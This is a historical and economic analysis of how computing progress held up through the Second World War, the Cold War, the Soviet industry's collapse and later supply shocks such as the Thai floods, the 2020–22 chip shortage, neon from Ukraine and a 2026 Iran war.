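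The war made ordinary calculators harder for civilians to buy. The American government restricted the production of office machines, while IBM made rifles and Burroughs made bombsights. Someone who wanted an adding machine in 1943 was worse off than in 1940, even though the best machine in the world was improving rapidly. Price-performance is an awkward measure for these years because Colossus was never for sale and ENIAC's only price was what the Army paid to have it built.

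### Machines that the war stopped

John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, began work on an electronic calculator in 1939 with his student Clifford Berry and a grant of a few thousand dollars. The machine used about 300 tubes and could solve up to 29 simultaneous linear equations. By 1942 the arithmetic worked, but the device that stored intermediate results on cards still made errors. Atanasoff then left for war research at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory. The college never completed the patent application, and a few years later it dismantled the machine to free the room. Mauchly had visited Iowa in 1941 and seen the work. In 1973 an American court struck down the ENIAC patent, ruling that Eckert and Mauchly had derived the electronic digital computer from Atanasoff. If the court was right, wartime funding helped develop Atanasoff's ideas through ENIAC, even though the war had ended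 his own project.

The engineer Konrad Zuse finished his Z3 in Berlin in May 1941. It used some 2,000 telephone relays, took its program from punched film, and was the first working machine that could carry out any sequence of arithmetic its user gave it. Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic version with about 2,000 tubes. Zuse said the military authorities turned it down because it would take two years or more, and they expected to have won the war by then. Air raids in the winter of 1943–44 destroyed the Z3 and Zuse's earlier machines. He got the nearly complete Z4 out of Berlin early in 1945 and hid it in a village in the Bavarian Alps. The Z4 entered regular service only in 1950, at a university in neutral Switzerland.

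After the war the Allies restricted German research in electronics for several years. The first electronic computer built in Germany, the G1 at Göttingen, began running in 1952, about seven years after ENIAC. Japan's first was the FUJIC, which an engineer at a camera-film company finished in 1956 to help design lenses. Japan's gap of 11 years is hard to blame on the bombing alone, since Japan had no machine like the Z3 to lose. Germany's gap is stronger evidence of the war's effect, because in 1941 Zuse had been as far along as anyone. By the report's definitions, this was a setback for Germany but not for the world frontier, since engineers in Pennsylvania and at Bletchley were by then working on machines thousands of times faster than Zuse's.

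### Did the war speed things up?

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, looked for lasting effects of the wartime research that the American government funded through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran. Between 1940 and 1945, the OSRD signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

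Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they worked out the OSRD's share of the patents that inventors filed in 1941–48. They then estimated

ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

for 1930 to 1970. The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and fields, the year effect removes national ups and downs, and βₜ shows whether clusters with more wartime money had pulled ahead by year t. Before 1940 they had not. Afterwards, doubling a cluster's OSRD share went with 20 percent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The most heavily funded clusters were by then producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money. In Middlesex County, home of MIT's radar laboratory,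 communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times as numerous as before it.

Firms that had worked for the OSRD filed only a small part of the extra patents, and controlling for later government funding did not change the result. New firms and firms that moved in from elsewhere added to the growth. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work had gathered enough people and skills in one place to make growth self-sustaining. The effect was strongest in electrical and electronic technology, which computing depended on.

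Clusters compete with each other. If an engineer leaves Ohio for Massachusetts, the gap between the two states widens but the country as a whole gains nothing. To measure the national effect, Gross and Sampat compared patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France. In the fields that received the most OSRD money, American patenting grew over 50 percent more than patenting in the other two countries. Part of that difference probably reflects wartime damage to Britain and France rather than an American gain, since Germany had occupied France for four years and Britain came out of the war nearly bankrupt.

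The study also provides limited evidence about the computer itself. Bush's programme greatly helped electronics, but the electronic computer got started without its support. The Army's Ordnance Department awarded the contract for ENIAC, and computing experts who advised Bush's organisation had been sceptical of the machine.

Wars also create demand, and demand might lower costs by giving manufacturers practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American war production to separate the effect of practice from progress that comes with time. They assumed that the cost of a product follows

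cost = c₀ × Z⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵃᵗ

where Z is the number made so far, b is the strength of learning from experience, and a is the rate at which cost falls whether or not anyone makes more.

In a normal market it is very hard to separate the effect of experience on cost from cost declines that would have happened anyway, because lower prices attract more buyers. Suppose experience has no effect, cost falls by 5 percent a year on its own, each 1 percent fall in price brings 1 percent more sales, and demand also grows by 5 percent a year for other reasons. Cumulative production then grows by 10 percent a year while cost falls by 5 percent. A researcher who plotted cost against cumulative production would wrongly conclude that each doubling of production reduces cost by 29 percent.

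The war removed much of this problem because the armed forces bought what the fighting required. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also rose and fell, so experience did not build up at a steady rate. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. Lafond and his co-authors ran the test on three sets of data.

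| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience, time held fixed | Share of the fall that came with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time mattered about equally. The contract prices are the weakest of the three data sets, because the effect of experience on them disappeared when each branch of the Army was allowed its own time trend. The results for hours of labour were much more robust.

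If computing works the same way, a four-year stop in production would delay progress by about two years, because the half that comes with time would continue. But "time" here stands for everything outside the production line, including research, better materials and advances in other industries. All of these continued in wartime America. They might not in a country under bombardment, and then that half of progress would stop too. Computers also differ from most of the products in the study, which factories made in large numbers to a nearly fixed design, whereas progress in computing has come mainly from replacing the design.

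Field is much more pessimistic about the war's effect on American industry. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. Had the earlier rate continued, productivity in 1948 would have been more than a third higher. The drop was steepest from 1941 to 1945, at 5.1 percent a year, according to Field's *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023). Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, and shortages kept interrupting their work.

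Productivity can fall even while the cost of each product is falling. In Field's example, a factory makes B-24 bombers ever more cheaply, then stops to retool for B-29s, which cost about three times as much. Costs fall during both production runs, but whether the factory has become more productive depends on whether a B-29 is worth three B-24s, and no market ever set a price on either. Any productivity figure for the war years is therefore uncertain. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is safer because both were years of mostly civilian production, though the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's thesis.

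Field argues that what workers learned by building bombers applied mostly to bombers, and lost its value when the orders stopped. I think he is largely right about manufacturing, but that computing was an exception. The United States stopped making B-24s in 1945 but went on to make thousands of computers, and the engineers who had learned to run large numbers of tubes at high speed for radar and ENIAC kept using that skill.

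### An industry out of reach of the bombers

Much of the work that led to the computer began in peacetime, although Nordhaus's data put the break in the cost trend during the war, at about 1944. Zuse started in the mid-1930s and Atanasoff in 1939. Howard Aiken of Harvard proposed a large automatic calculator in 1937, and IBM agreed to build it before the United States entered the war. With that many people working on similar machines, somebody would probably have built an electronic computer by the 1950s without any war. Even so, a difference of a few years matters a great deal because costs fell so fast afterwards. At Nordhaus's rate for the decade after 1945, a break five years earlier would make computing about nine times cheaper at any later date within that decade, and a break five years later would make it about nine times more expensive.

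Whether a war helps or harms computing seems to depend heavily on where the bombs fall. American tube factories, laboratories and universities worked through the whole war without an air raid. Britain was bombed, but Bletchley Park and the Post Office's research station kept going. Germany lost its machines, but this hardly shows in the long-run charts because the work was further along elsewhere. The Second World War is therefore good evidence that computing can survive a world war in which the leading country's industry stays intact, but there has not yet been a war that destroyed the leader's industry.

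Germany's recovery is only a rough guide to what would have happened if bombs had also wrecked the laboratories in Pennsylvania, Cambridge and Manchester. German and Japanese engineers who started building computers around 1950 could read American and British reports, and they knew that a computer could be built. Without those laboratories, there would have been much less to copy.

The computing industry of 1945 would have been easy to rebuild by later standards. A small team could build the best computer in the world in a university building for half a million dollars, using tubes and other parts that the radio industry already made by the million. After most of Zuse's work was destroyed, he saved what was left by loading it onto a train.

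## The Cold War and the fall of the Soviet computer industry

For more than forty years after 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other without fighting directly. Both governments wanted computers for air defence, code-breaking and nuclear weapon design, and by the early 1950s both had engineers who could build them. The American industry became the world leader, while the Soviet industry largely gave up its own designs in the late 1960s, spent two decades copying American ones, and mostly disappeared after the Soviet state collapsed in 1991.

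### Air defence and the early computer makers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the American government asked MIT to design a system for tracking bombers on their way to North America, called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a computer, which combined them into one picture of the sky. An operator selected an aircraft by aiming a light gun at the screen, and the computer worked out how best to use fighters and missiles against it.

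IBM built the computers for SAGE. According to the company, the project brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and more than 7,000 of its employees were working on it by 1958. Each of the system's 56 computers cost $30 million, about 60 times the price of ENIAC, and the whole system cost some $8 billion. Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, writes that over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s came from the Air Force. IBM used the magnetic memory developed for SAGE in its commercial machines, and its experience of linking distant terminals to one computer led to Sabre, the first online system for booking airline seats.

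Other companies also depended on the government. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reports that federal money paid for 59 percent of the computer research at seven large American firms between 1949 and 1959. Expected federal sales also helped persuade IBM to go ahead with the IBM 650, which sold 1,800 units and became the best-selling commercial computer of the decade. IBM had expected to sell only 250, including 50 to the federal government.

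The American armed forces also wanted outsiders to understand the technology, because they expected to need a large industry to supply them. They let the plans for a computer at Princeton circulate so widely that other laboratories built half a dozen versions of it. Mowery contrasts this with the secrecy of the British and Soviet militaries.

### Chips for missiles and moon rockets

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit in 1958. He had no government funding, though he knew that the armed forces wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce integrated circuits. Private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest, decided against using the circuits in the System/360, the family of computers it was designing.

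The armed forces had better reasons to take the risk. A 1952 study found that faulty tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were more dependable, but complex equipment needed so many of them that the connections between them became a common point of failure. An integrated circuit eliminated many of those connections. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Apollo used about 60 percent of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman was the largest single buyer. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that the company that built the missile's guidance system bought $16 million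 worth of chips that year, about a fifth of all sales.

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reproduces the economist John Tilton's estimates of the government's share. The table combines them with his estimates of average prices.

| Year | Integrated circuits sold, $ million | Share bought by the government | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
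| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

The early shares are rough estimates. Electronics World surveyed manufacturers and put the military share for 1964 at about 65 percent, well below Tilton's 85 percent for the government as a whole.

Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. By the end of 1968 manufacturers had made about 3,000 times as many chips in total as by the end of 1962, or between 11 and 12 doublings, while the price had fallen 21-fold. The price therefore fell about 23 percent per doubling, within the range of 20 to 30 percent that Tilton gave for early semiconductor devices. Practice probably doesn't account for the whole fall, since Lafond and his co-authors found that about half the fall in the cost of wartime products came with time, regardless of volume.

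Military buyers also required a "second source", meaning another American company that could make an identical chip, so that problems at one supplier would not delay a missile. This forced firms to share their designs and manufacturing processes with competitors. It also meant that a company's knowledge could stay in the industry if the company failed.

### Would business have paid for it anyway?

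General Bernard Schriever headed the Air Force Systems Command, which was responsible for developing the service's new weapons. In his foreword to its *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (about 1965), he credited the birth of the integrated circuit to Pentagon policy, Air Force management and a "spirited response by industry". A 1977 MIT study, which Slomovic quotes, found that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence projects. The Army, Navy and Air Force had each run a programme to shrink electronics in the 1950s, and Kilby's circuit did not fit any of them. The study's account of the invention is more convincing than Schriever's, but it leaves open who would have bought the first chips.

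Slomovic considers the argument that the industry would have developed without the government, only a few years later. The telephone system needed transistors to switch calls, and computer makers would eventually have needed integrated circuits because machines with more parts break down more often. She doubts that anyone can settle this, since new chips led to new uses, which in turn prompted more new chips.

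Tilton's figures suggest a lower limit for the delay. The government bought about 100 million of the 244 million chips made by the end of 1968. If it had bought none, and civilian customers had bought exactly as many as they did, the industry would have had less practice, and at 23 percent per doubling the 1968 price would have been about a quarter higher. Prices were falling so fast that this means a delay of about seven months. But civilian customers bought chips in large numbers only once they were cheap, and they became cheap after the government had bought seven of every eight made up to the end of 1964, at average prices of $18.50 or more. With nobody willing to pay $50, this process would have started later, and Slomovic's estimate of a few years seems about right. The delay need not have been much longer, because manufacturers were already courting industrial customers. In May 1964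 the trade magazine Electronics asked whether Fairchild's low-priced chips for industry had started a price war.

Civilian buyers became the main market for integrated circuits in the late 1960s. The government's share of purchases fell below half in 1967, and by 1969 computer makers were buying 44 percent of the total and the government 36 percent. By 1978 the government's share was down to 10 percent. The change had come earlier for complete computers. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than a tenth of the machines installed in the United States.

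By the 1980s, commercial chips were outpacing the government's own efforts, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon spent nearly $900 million on a programme to catch up, but Mowery judges that the programme missed its objectives. Progress in chips no longer depended on the arms race, so the end of the Cold War did not threaten it.

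### From original Soviet designs to copies of IBM

Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had a small electronic computer, the MESM, in regular use by the end of 1951, about two and a half years after the one at Cambridge. Other Soviet groups followed with their own designs. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes several schools of computer design in Russia and Ukraine, one of which produced the Setun, a computer that used base three instead of base two.

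Lebedev's BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967, was the best of the original Soviet machines. It could do about a million operations a second, roughly a third as many as the American CDC 6600 of 1964. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of computing in the Eastern bloc, rates it close to the Western state of the art. Soviet factories built 355 and were still making them in 1987, when the design was more than twenty years old.

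Soviet designers had produced too many kinds of computer and too few of each. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* lists the BESM-6, Vesna, M-220, Ural, Minsk and Razdan as all finished or nearly finished by the mid-1960s. These machines could not easily share programs or data. The BESM-6 stored each character in six bits and the Minsk-32 in seven, while IBM had settled on eight. In 1967 the Soviet leadership accepted its experts' view that earlier attempts to speed up the industry had failed and that the gap with the West was growing.

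That year the Communist Party's Central Committee passed Resolution 1180/420. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick called it the "make-or-take" decision, a name Cappiello also uses in a University of Maryland thesis. The government could keep struggling to mass-produce its own designs or take Western ones. It announced a new family of computers, the Ryad, and five East European countries joined the project in 1969. By then, according to the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the partners had apparently made the final decision to copy the System/360.

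The Soviet Union had good reasons to copy IBM's System/360. Its small and large models could run the same programs, and it already had an enormous amount of software. Soviet engineers would build a machine that obeyed the same instructions, so that it could run IBM's programs, but they would not copy every circuit because their factories could not make the same parts. According to Kuzminskiy, Soviet organisations failed to get a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967, though Fujitsu and Hitachi later got one. The Soviet bloc used IBM's software anyway. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the decision to copy IBM a great American victory in the Cold War.

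Copying cannot start until the original exists, so a country that copies at a steady speed stays a fixed number of years behind. The Ryad-1 models, based on IBM's System/360, and the Ryad-2 models, based on its successor, each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines. At Nordhaus's rate of decline in computing costs for 1965–75, a lag of seven and a half years meant paying about 15 times as much for the same calculation, even if Soviet factories had matched IBM's old costs.

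### Export controls and the Soviet lag

In January 1950 Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee, known as CoCom, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists 15 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The controls covered the best computers and the equipment for making them. The CIA had earlier judged that the Soviet Union might produce a computer suitable for economic data processing by 1975 if it could buy Western production equipment and know-how. That computer would still be a copy of one that American factories had mastered in 1964.

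The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) provides the fullest comparison of American and Soviet computing, using information up to November 1984. It measures the Soviet lag mainly by comparing the dates when equivalent products from the two countries first reached customers.

| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors (a computer's processor on one chip) | 4–6 years |
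| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (Ryad) | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years, with no Soviet machine yet |

First delivery dates understate the Soviet lag, because a factory might deliver one good machine and then struggle to make a hundred. The CIA added about four years to the mainframe lag to account for quantity, quality and value for money. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output also held back quality, because mass production is how chipmakers find out which steps ruin their chips.

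The planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running across the bloc by 1980, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2*. *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, a post on an internet forum, gives a total of just over 15,000 machines built by 1998. If that count covers the whole bloc, three decades of production came to less than half the number planned for 1980.

Soviet industry could still produce small numbers of machines for customers the state cared about. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had built five to ten Elbrus-1 computers a year since 1979, while the American company Cray delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year. The Elbrus-1 was much less powerful than Cray's machines, and emigrants often said it was for missile defence.

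Export controls seem to have caused only part of the Soviet lag in computing. The Soviet Union got round many of them. The National Academies reported that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 percent of the items they acquired were under export control. In a 1985 paper, the CIA blamed the lag mainly on domestic problems, such as managers who gained nothing by taking risks, secrecy between institutes, and designers who handed over machines that the factories could not make. But the CIA also expected that acquiring complete Western factories would narrow particular gaps, at least for a while, which suggests that the controls on production equipment mattered.

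The gain from such a factory could be limited. A Japanese firm built a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. It handed the plant over in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memories itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under a twentieth of capacity, because the Soviet metal was too poor in quality.

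The Soviet lag had grown since the BESM-6, which trailed the best American computer by only a few years. It is less clear that the lag kept growing after the late 1970s, when Time magazine reported that Western experts put it at three to ten years, close to the CIA's range for 1984. Even a fixed lag was bad, because the number of chips and computers in use in the West was growing so fast.

East Germany tried to escape this dependence by making its own memory chips. In September 1988 the state company Carl Zeiss Jena gave the country's leader, Erich Honecker, a sample chip that could store a million bits. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years. In October 1989 the chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed subsidies of more than three billion marks a year. East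 Germany ceased to exist within a year, but its chip engineers remained in Dresden. Siemens and the American company AMD built chip factories there in the 1990s, and the city became one of Europe's main centres of chipmaking.

### After 1991

The break-up of the Soviet Union divided its computer industry between countries. The main plant for the large Ryad machines was in Minsk, Belarus. Factories in Kiev and Severodonetsk, which made minicomputers, were in Ukraine, and the memory plant in Yerevan was in Armenia. Each plant lost suppliers and customers that were now in other countries. The ministries that had ordered computers ran out of money, while firms and offices that had waited years for a Soviet machine could now import a personal computer. CoCom, which had restricted Western computer exports to the Soviet bloc, closed in 1994.

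Some production continued, with the last Ryad machines dating from 1998, but new designs stalled. Engineers built a prototype of the Elbrus-3 in the early 1990s, but it never went into production. According to Russia's official statistics, the number of people working in research and development in all fields fell from about 1.5 million in 1992 to about 0.9 million in 2000. Many of those who left took other jobs in Russia, but some of the best computer designers went to Western companies. Vladimir Pentkovski, who had worked on the Elbrus machines, became one of the main designers of Intel's Pentium III, and in 2004 Intel hired much of the remaining Elbrus team.

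The two leading Russian chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, survived the 1990s partly by exporting simple chips for watches and calculators. In about 2007 Mikron began to install a process licensed from the European company STMicroelectronics. It produced features 180 nanometres across, a size the leading manufacturers had been using since 1999. Angstrem bought second-hand equipment from AMD's fab in Dresden, and the company it set up to run the equipment went bankrupt in 2019. Designers in Moscow still produced new Elbrus processors, but Russian fabs could not make the better ones, so the designers had them made in Taiwan until sanctions stopped this in 2022.

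This was a setback for Russia, which has only partly recovered from it. Progress at the world frontier did not pause. The Soviet Union fell apart in the middle of the fastest decade in Nordhaus's record. American companies led in processors and software, Japanese companies led in memory chips, and South Korean and Taiwanese firms were entering the business. None of them needed Soviet machines, and they had customers all over the world.

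A computing trend can survive the collapse of one country's industry if another country at or near the frontier has the engineers, factories and suppliers to make the best machines, and customers who can keep paying for them. The Soviet case met this condition easily because the industry that collapsed was years behind. The condition would be much harder to meet after the loss of Taiwan, where one company now makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

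The Cold War is also unusual among the disasters that computing survived, because the rivalry increased the resources that people devoted to computing. Cold War spending provided most of IBM's early computing revenue and paid for the first chips when nobody else would buy them. A direct war between the superpowers would have threatened computing, but none took place. By the time the last SAGE centre opened in 1962, the main threat came from ballistic missiles. The system was too slow to counter them, so it could not have protected the factories in New York State where IBM had built it. Les Earnest, one of its engineers, called it "a great peacetime defense system" in a lecture described in *History of Computing #1* in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine.

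## Supply shocks from 1973 to 2026

No war has yet destroyed a factory that makes the world's best chips, but since the early 1970s the leading companies have several times lost fuel, parts, materials or customers at short notice. Their recoveries are a better guide to the future than the Soviet collapse, which ruined an industry that the rest of the world did not depend on.

### The oil shock and the financial crisis

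In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Chipmakers were affected mainly by the recession that followed. Intel's revenue doubled in 1974, hardly grew in 1975, and rose by about two-thirds in 1976. Chipmakers still released new products during this time, including the processor used in the first popular personal computer kits. The cost of computing fell more slowly after 1975, but Nordhaus did not settle on a cause.

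The financial crisis of 2008 reduced demand for chips rather than supply. World chip sales fell by about 9 percent in 2009 and rose by about 32 percent in 2010. Revenue at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, was 55 percent lower in the first quarter of 2009 than a year earlier, but only about 3 percent lower by the third quarter. The German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt, and its rivals took over its customers. Intel kept spending on its next manufacturing process, and the first chips made with it reached buyers in January 2010, a little over two years after those made with the previous one. That was Intel's normal interval, so the crisis does not seem to have delayed advances in chip manufacturing.

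### Hard disks after the Thai floods

In October 2011, floodwater rose to 1.8 metres at Western Digital's disk factory in Bang Pa-In, north of Bangkok, and stayed for more than a month. Thailand had made 40 to 45 percent of the world's hard disks in the first half of that year. Nearly half of this production capacity was in the path of the water, according to estimates by the research firm IDC reported in CDRinfo's *Thai Floods Expected To Hurt PCs In 2012*.

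World shipments fell 30 percent, from 175.2 million disks in the third quarter to 123.3 million in the fourth, according to figures from another research firm, IHS, reported in the trade magazine TWICE. Losing half of Thailand's output would have reduced world output by only a little over 20 percent. A shortage of parts probably caused the rest of the drop, because flooded Thai suppliers also served disk factories that had stayed dry.

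The average price of a disk rose by 24 percent in the same quarter, so although the industry sold 30 percent fewer disks, its revenue fell by only about 13 percent. People who bought single disks from shops, without the contracts and stocks that big computer makers had, paid far more than the average. *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, a post on the blog mrb, tracked one common size at an American online shop and found that its price had nearly tripled.

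Manufacturers also chose which customers to supply first. Disks for company servers made up only 7 or 8 percent of world output but earned higher margins, so IDC expected manufacturers to restore production of these disks first, according to PresseBox. Buyers of ordinary personal computers had to wait longer.

Western Digital was producing disks again after 46 days, although its factory had been full of dirty water and even a speck of dust can ruin a disk. *Crisis management*, a case study based on interviews with the company's recovery staff, credits the company's people and leadership, its cash reserves, support from outsiders such as suppliers, and its search for other sources of parts. The staff had a reason to stress leadership, but the cash must have helped a good deal too.

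Returning to full output took longer. IDC expected cleaning and repairs to take most of the first half of 2012. A year after the flood, IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* found that the industry had rebuilt faster than analysts expected and was earning higher margins than before.

Disk prices recovered more slowly than production. In June 2012, IHS predicted that output would be back to normal by the third quarter but that prices would not return to their old level until 2014, according to *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012). IDC thought that manufacturers were using the shortage to undo price cuts they had made since 2009, according to *HDD industry hits reset on prices, markets, technologies post-floods* (Semiconductor Digest, 2012). Manufacturers also faced less competition because Seagate was taking over Samsung's disk business and Western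 Digital was buying Hitachi's.

The long-run fall in hard disk prices did slow at about this time. The price of a gigabyte had been halving in less than two years, but between 2009 and 2017 it took about four years to halve. The flood is unlikely to be the main reason, since the factories had recovered by the end of 2012. Engineers were finding it harder to pack more data onto a disk, and only three large manufacturers were left.

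### The chip shortage of 2020–22

In the spring of 2020, carmakers closed their plants because of the pandemic and cancelled their orders for chips. People working at home were buying laptops, and the fabs gave the carmakers' capacity to electronics companies. When car sales picked up that autumn, the carmakers faced a long wait behind other customers. A chip takes about three months to make, and a new fab takes two years or more to build.

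Several disruptions then made the shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to fabs in Austin, Texas. In March a fire damaged a Japanese plant belonging to Renesas, a major supplier of car chips. That summer, Covid outbreaks closed factories in Malaysia that package and test chips. Other plants would normally have made up much of the loss, but nearly all were already running at full capacity.

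The US Department of Commerce surveyed chip buyers and found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. A buyer with five days' stock may have to stop an assembly line if a supplier closes for a week. The average wait between ordering a chip and receiving it grew from about three months before the pandemic to about six in the spring of 2022.

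The industry nevertheless made more chips in 2021 than ever before, about 1.15 trillion, and its sales rose by 26 percent. The shortage occurred because demand grew faster than fabs could expand production and because customers panicked and ordered more than they needed. Carmakers lost production of nearly eight million vehicles that year, according to the consultancy AlixPartners. Cars mostly use cheap chips made with old processes, and few chip companies wanted to build new fabs for them because they earn little.

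Graphics cards were the most visibly affected part of computing. In 2021 many sold for two or three times their list price, partly because people were buying them to mine cryptocurrency. The cost of computation on such chips had been halving every 3.7 years, according to Coyle and Hampton's figures, so doubling the price cancelled 3.7 years of progress for anyone buying then. By mid-2022 cards were selling near their list prices again.

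Progress at the frontier continued throughout. TSMC began mass production with its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022. (These names no longer measure any part of the chip.) The gap was somewhat longer than usual, though 3-nanometre chips were also technically hard to make. Nvidia's H100 came two years after its A100.

The shortage ended mainly because demand fell. In the second half of 2022, people bought fewer computers and phones, companies that had over-ordered used up their stocks, and the price of memory collapsed. World chip sales fell by about 8 percent in 2023. Many of the fabs that companies had started during the shortage opened after it ended.

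### Neon from Ukraine

Chipmakers print most of the patterns on a chip with ultraviolet lasers. The gas in these lasers is mostly neon, which has to be at least 99.999 percent pure. The Royal Society of Chemistry explains that neon is a by-product of steelmaking, because steelworks separate air to get oxygen for their furnaces and can collect the traces of neon at the same time. Ukraine inherited large steelworks from the Soviet Union, along with companies that knew how to purify neon.

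The industry had already had a warning in 2014, when Russia occupied Crimea. Ukraine supplied about 70 percent of chipmakers' neon at the time, and the price rose by more than 600 percent, according to the US International Trade Commission. The price fell back fairly quickly. Laser makers then redesigned their equipment to use less neon, and some chipmakers arranged supplies from elsewhere.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the country's two main neon producers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work. They had been making 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). The optics society SPIE puts their combined output at 25,000 to 35,000 cubic metres a month, or about 22 to 32 tonnes. Chipmakers worldwide were using about 45 tonnes a month. Such small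 quantities are easy to store, and large chipmakers could keep months of supply. Estimates of their stocks ranged from one to twelve months, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

In mid-2022 Russia restricted exports of neon and similar gases, and both Intel and the equipment maker Applied Materials expected supplies to stay tight well into 2023. But the South China Morning Post reported that China, already a large producer, was likely to reach half of the world market. A South Korean steelmaker had opened a neon plant in January, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Deep Dive, a Canadian business site, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix, the two biggest makers of memory chips, were already getting neon from plants in China. New suppliers needed several months to get their gas certified, and chipmakers had enough in stock to last until then.

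No large chipmaker is known to have stopped a production line for lack of neon. World chip sales still grew by about 3 percent in 2022, and the price of neon had fallen most of the way back by the following year. The slump in demand for computers and phones in late 2022 helped, because fabs with fewer orders use less gas. The effect of the neon shortage on the long-run trend in computing was too small to measure.

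### The Iran war and the argument from high margins

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and ships largely stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 10 April, two days after the two sides agreed to a ceasefire, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The closure had cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) supply and a third of its helium supply. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent.

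Both losses threatened chipmaking in Asia. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from natural gas, and TSMC's fabs in Taiwan make nearly all the leading-edge chips for AI. Fabs use helium to cool silicon wafers and keep other gases away from them. But Epoch AI predicted that the war would probably not interrupt production, because chipmakers earn so much from each unit of power or gas that they could outbid almost anyone else.

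TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. Epoch AI estimated that this cost about $3 billion at the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, or under 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. The true share is slightly higher, at 3.3 percent (NT$95 billion of NT$2.89 trillion), but the difference does not weaken the argument.

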